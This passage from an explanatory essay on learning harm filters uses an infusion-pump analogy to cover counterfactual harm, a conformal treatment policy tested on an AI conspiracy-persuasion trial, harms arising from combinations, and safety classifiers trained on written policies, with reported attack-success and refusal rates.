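If k is 1 or less, average damage is infinite. Labels are a poor way to estimate k, since the worst cases are too rare to appear in most samples. Capping the possible damage is usually better than trying to estimate k. For example, a pump whose reservoir holds only 40 milliliters can't deliver more than that before someone refills it, whatever its filter permits.

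Severity is also partly a matter of judgment. The raters in *PluriHarms* gave higher scores to prompts involving direct, physical dangers, such as self-harm or harm to children, and lower scores to prompts involving psychological or social harm. A bound weighted by their scores would therefore count psychological harm less than physical harm.

### Harm compared with what would have happened

So far, a harmful setting has been one that injures the patient. But a patient who dies after treatment might have died without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines an action as harming someone if they would have been better off under a default action, such as no treatment.

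Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Eighty percent of patients survive with either treatment, but only treatment 2 harms anyone. Half of the patients it kills, or 10 percent of all patients, would have survived without treatment.

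Nobody can label an individual case for this kind of harm, because each patient either receives the treatment or doesn't. If a treated patient dies, the record doesn't show whether the patient would have lived without the treatment.

Even a perfect trial leaves a wide range of possibilities. Suppose 30 percent of patients have a bad outcome with a treatment and 20 percent have one without it. These figures are consistent with both of the following:

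| Outcome for each patient | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Bad either way | 20% | 0% |
| Bad only with treatment (harmed) | 10% | 30% |
| Bad only without treatment (helped) | 0% | 20% |
| Good either way | 70% | 50% |

The share of patients harmed can be anywhere from 10 to 30 percent. A larger trial would measure the 30 and 20 percent figures more precisely, but it would not narrow this range.

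Knowing more about the patients can narrow the range for the share harmed. Suppose a blood test divides them into two equal groups. In the first, bad outcomes occur in 50 percent of patients with treatment and in none without it, so the treatment harms exactly half of them. In the second, the rates are 10 percent with treatment and 40 percent without, so it harms at most 10 percent. The overall share harmed must then be between 25 and 30 percent.

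Richens and colleagues also proved that this problem affects any system trained only on actual outcomes, including human ratings of them. If people's preferences depend to some degree on outcomes, the environment can always change in a way that lets the training objective favor a needlessly harmful action. An action is needlessly harmful if another action does less harm and is at least as good on average. Retraining in the new environment doesn't help. The theorem doesn't establish how likely such a change is, so it rules out a universal guarantee without showing that ordinary training usually fails.

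One proposal is to give harm extra weight when choosing an action. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 percent and average benefit by only 2 percent. But this result depends on an assumption about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which the trial data can't confirm. Whether an action counts as harmful also depends on the default it is compared with. A dose too weak to save a patient is harmless compared with no treatment, but harmful compared with standard care.

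### Limiting counterfactual harm without observing it

A system can limit this kind of harm without identifying who was harmed. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, published a method for this in September. It decides whom to treat and ensures that the probability of treating someone and harming them is at most a chosen α. In its simplest form, it uses a trial that assigned half of the patients to treatment at random:

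1. Use part of the data to build a score that ranks patients by how much they are likely to gain relative to their risk of harm.
2. In the rest of the data, mark every patient who might be a case of harm. These are the treated patients with bad outcomes and the untreated patients with good ones.
3. For a new patient, count the marked patients who rank at least as well. Add 1, and divide by the number of patients in this part of the data plus 1.
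4. Treat the new patient only if the result is at most α.

The method works because anyone whom treatment would harm has a bad outcome with it and a good outcome without it. Step 2 therefore marks every such patient, whichever group they were in. It also marks many patients whom treatment wouldn't harm, which makes the method cautious. Jin and Egami reduce the number of these extra marks by using only the more informative group for each type of patient. They prove that, given enough data and accurate predictions, the method then treats people as effectively as any equally safe rule can. As with conformal calibration, the guarantee still holds if the score is bad, but the method is less useful.

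They applied the method to a trial in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 out of 100 after the conversation. Of the treated people, 27 percent reached it, compared with 10 percent of those who had a neutral conversation. A person counted as harmed if the neutral conversation would have brought their score below 50 but the treatment would not. The table shows results for 667 people whose data the method had not used, with α set to 2.5 percent.

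| | Treat everyone | Jin and Egami's method |
|---|---|---|
| People treated | 667 | 605 |
| Estimated limit on share harmed | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Good outcomes | 27.4% | 25.4% |

The standard errors on the two harm estimates are about 1 percentage point, so the data alone don't firmly establish that the method reduced harm; the guarantee comes from the proof.

If nothing distinguishes one patient from another, the guarantee can rule out treating most of them. In the example with bad outcomes at 30 and 20 percent, a hospital that wanted α = 2.5 percent could treat only one patient in 12, because it would have to allow for harm to 30 percent of those it treats. The method also needs data on both treated and untreated people, so it isn't practical for harms too serious to risk in a trial. It classes outcomes only as good or bad, so a death and a mild reaction count equally.

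### Harm in combinations

Some harms result only from a combination of behaviors. Suppose a sedative and a painkiller are each safe at a certain dose, but together they stop the patient's breathing. Nurses who label each infusion separately will correctly mark both as safe. A pump that learns these labels without error will still permit the fatal combination.

Labeling more single infusions doesn't help, because those labels are the same whether the combination is deadly or harmless. The nurses have to label combinations, and a thousand infusions form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Without an assumption about which combinations resemble each other, the no-free-lunch theorem applies to combinations as it did to single settings.

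The right assumption can make the problem easy. Suppose harm depends only on how much of one drug a patient receives in a day, but the limit is unknown. The pump can treat each day as one behavior and permit totals up to the highest that nurses have marked safe. With 99 percent confidence, about 4,600 safe days are enough to limit false alarms to one safe day in 1,000, and in the realizable case the pump never permits an overdose. This works only if the pump has a record of every dose. If two pumps deliver the two drugs and neither has access to the other's record, no amount of training will enable either one to detect the combination.

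For chatbots, the smallest useful combination is a request and its answer. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 such pairs and found 1,535 harmful ones, or 3.7 percent. The labels for requests often differed from those for whole exchanges, mostly because a model answered a malicious request safely. Whether a request led to harm also depended on the model. A filter that judges only requests would therefore raise many false alarms on these exchanges. The results don't measure how often harm builds up over a long conversation or across several users.

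### Written rules

A written rule can cover combinations that nobody has labeled. For example, a hospital can forbid a pump from giving two particular drugs together even if no labeled example includes both. People can also argue about a rule's wording before anyone gets hurt.

One of the two main ways AI developers use written rules is to have a model read the policy each time it classifies something, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss-safeguard models in October 2025, it tested them on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded on 46 percent of test inputs, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5 on 43 percent. This measure is demanding, but the results suggest that a model can read a policy without applying it reliably.

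Developers can also use a written policy to generate training examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, then trained filters on a large set of labeled examples that language models generated from it. In a test with 10,000 generated attacks, 86 percent succeeded on an unprotected model and 4.4 percent on a model protected by the filters. The protected model refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a version that refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. It judges each answer in the context of the whole conversation, which addresses a weakness of the earlier system, which judged answers in isolation.

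Developers can easily generate many examples of harms that rarely occur, but the labels depend on how the language model interprets the constitution. If it consistently misinterprets a rule, the filter learns the same mistake, just as the pump learned the nurses' habits. The 4.4 percent is also an average over one set of attacks, so it doesn't limit what a determined attacker could find.

A rule still leaves much to judgment. "Never injure the patient" is correct but doesn't specify which pump settings cause injury. "Never exceed 10 milliliters per hour" is easy to enforce, but how well it protects the patient depends on the evidence for choosing 10. Rules about meaning or consequences may be undecidable. People can also interpret the same text differently, as the three psychiatrists did when they disagreed despite having the same rubric.

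In learning theory terms, a written rule replaces a broad concept class with a much smaller one, which can greatly reduce the number of labels a filter needs. Developers still have to test the filter on labeled cases to find out how often it breaks the rule, and they need evidence about what happens to patients to find out whether the rule prevents harm.
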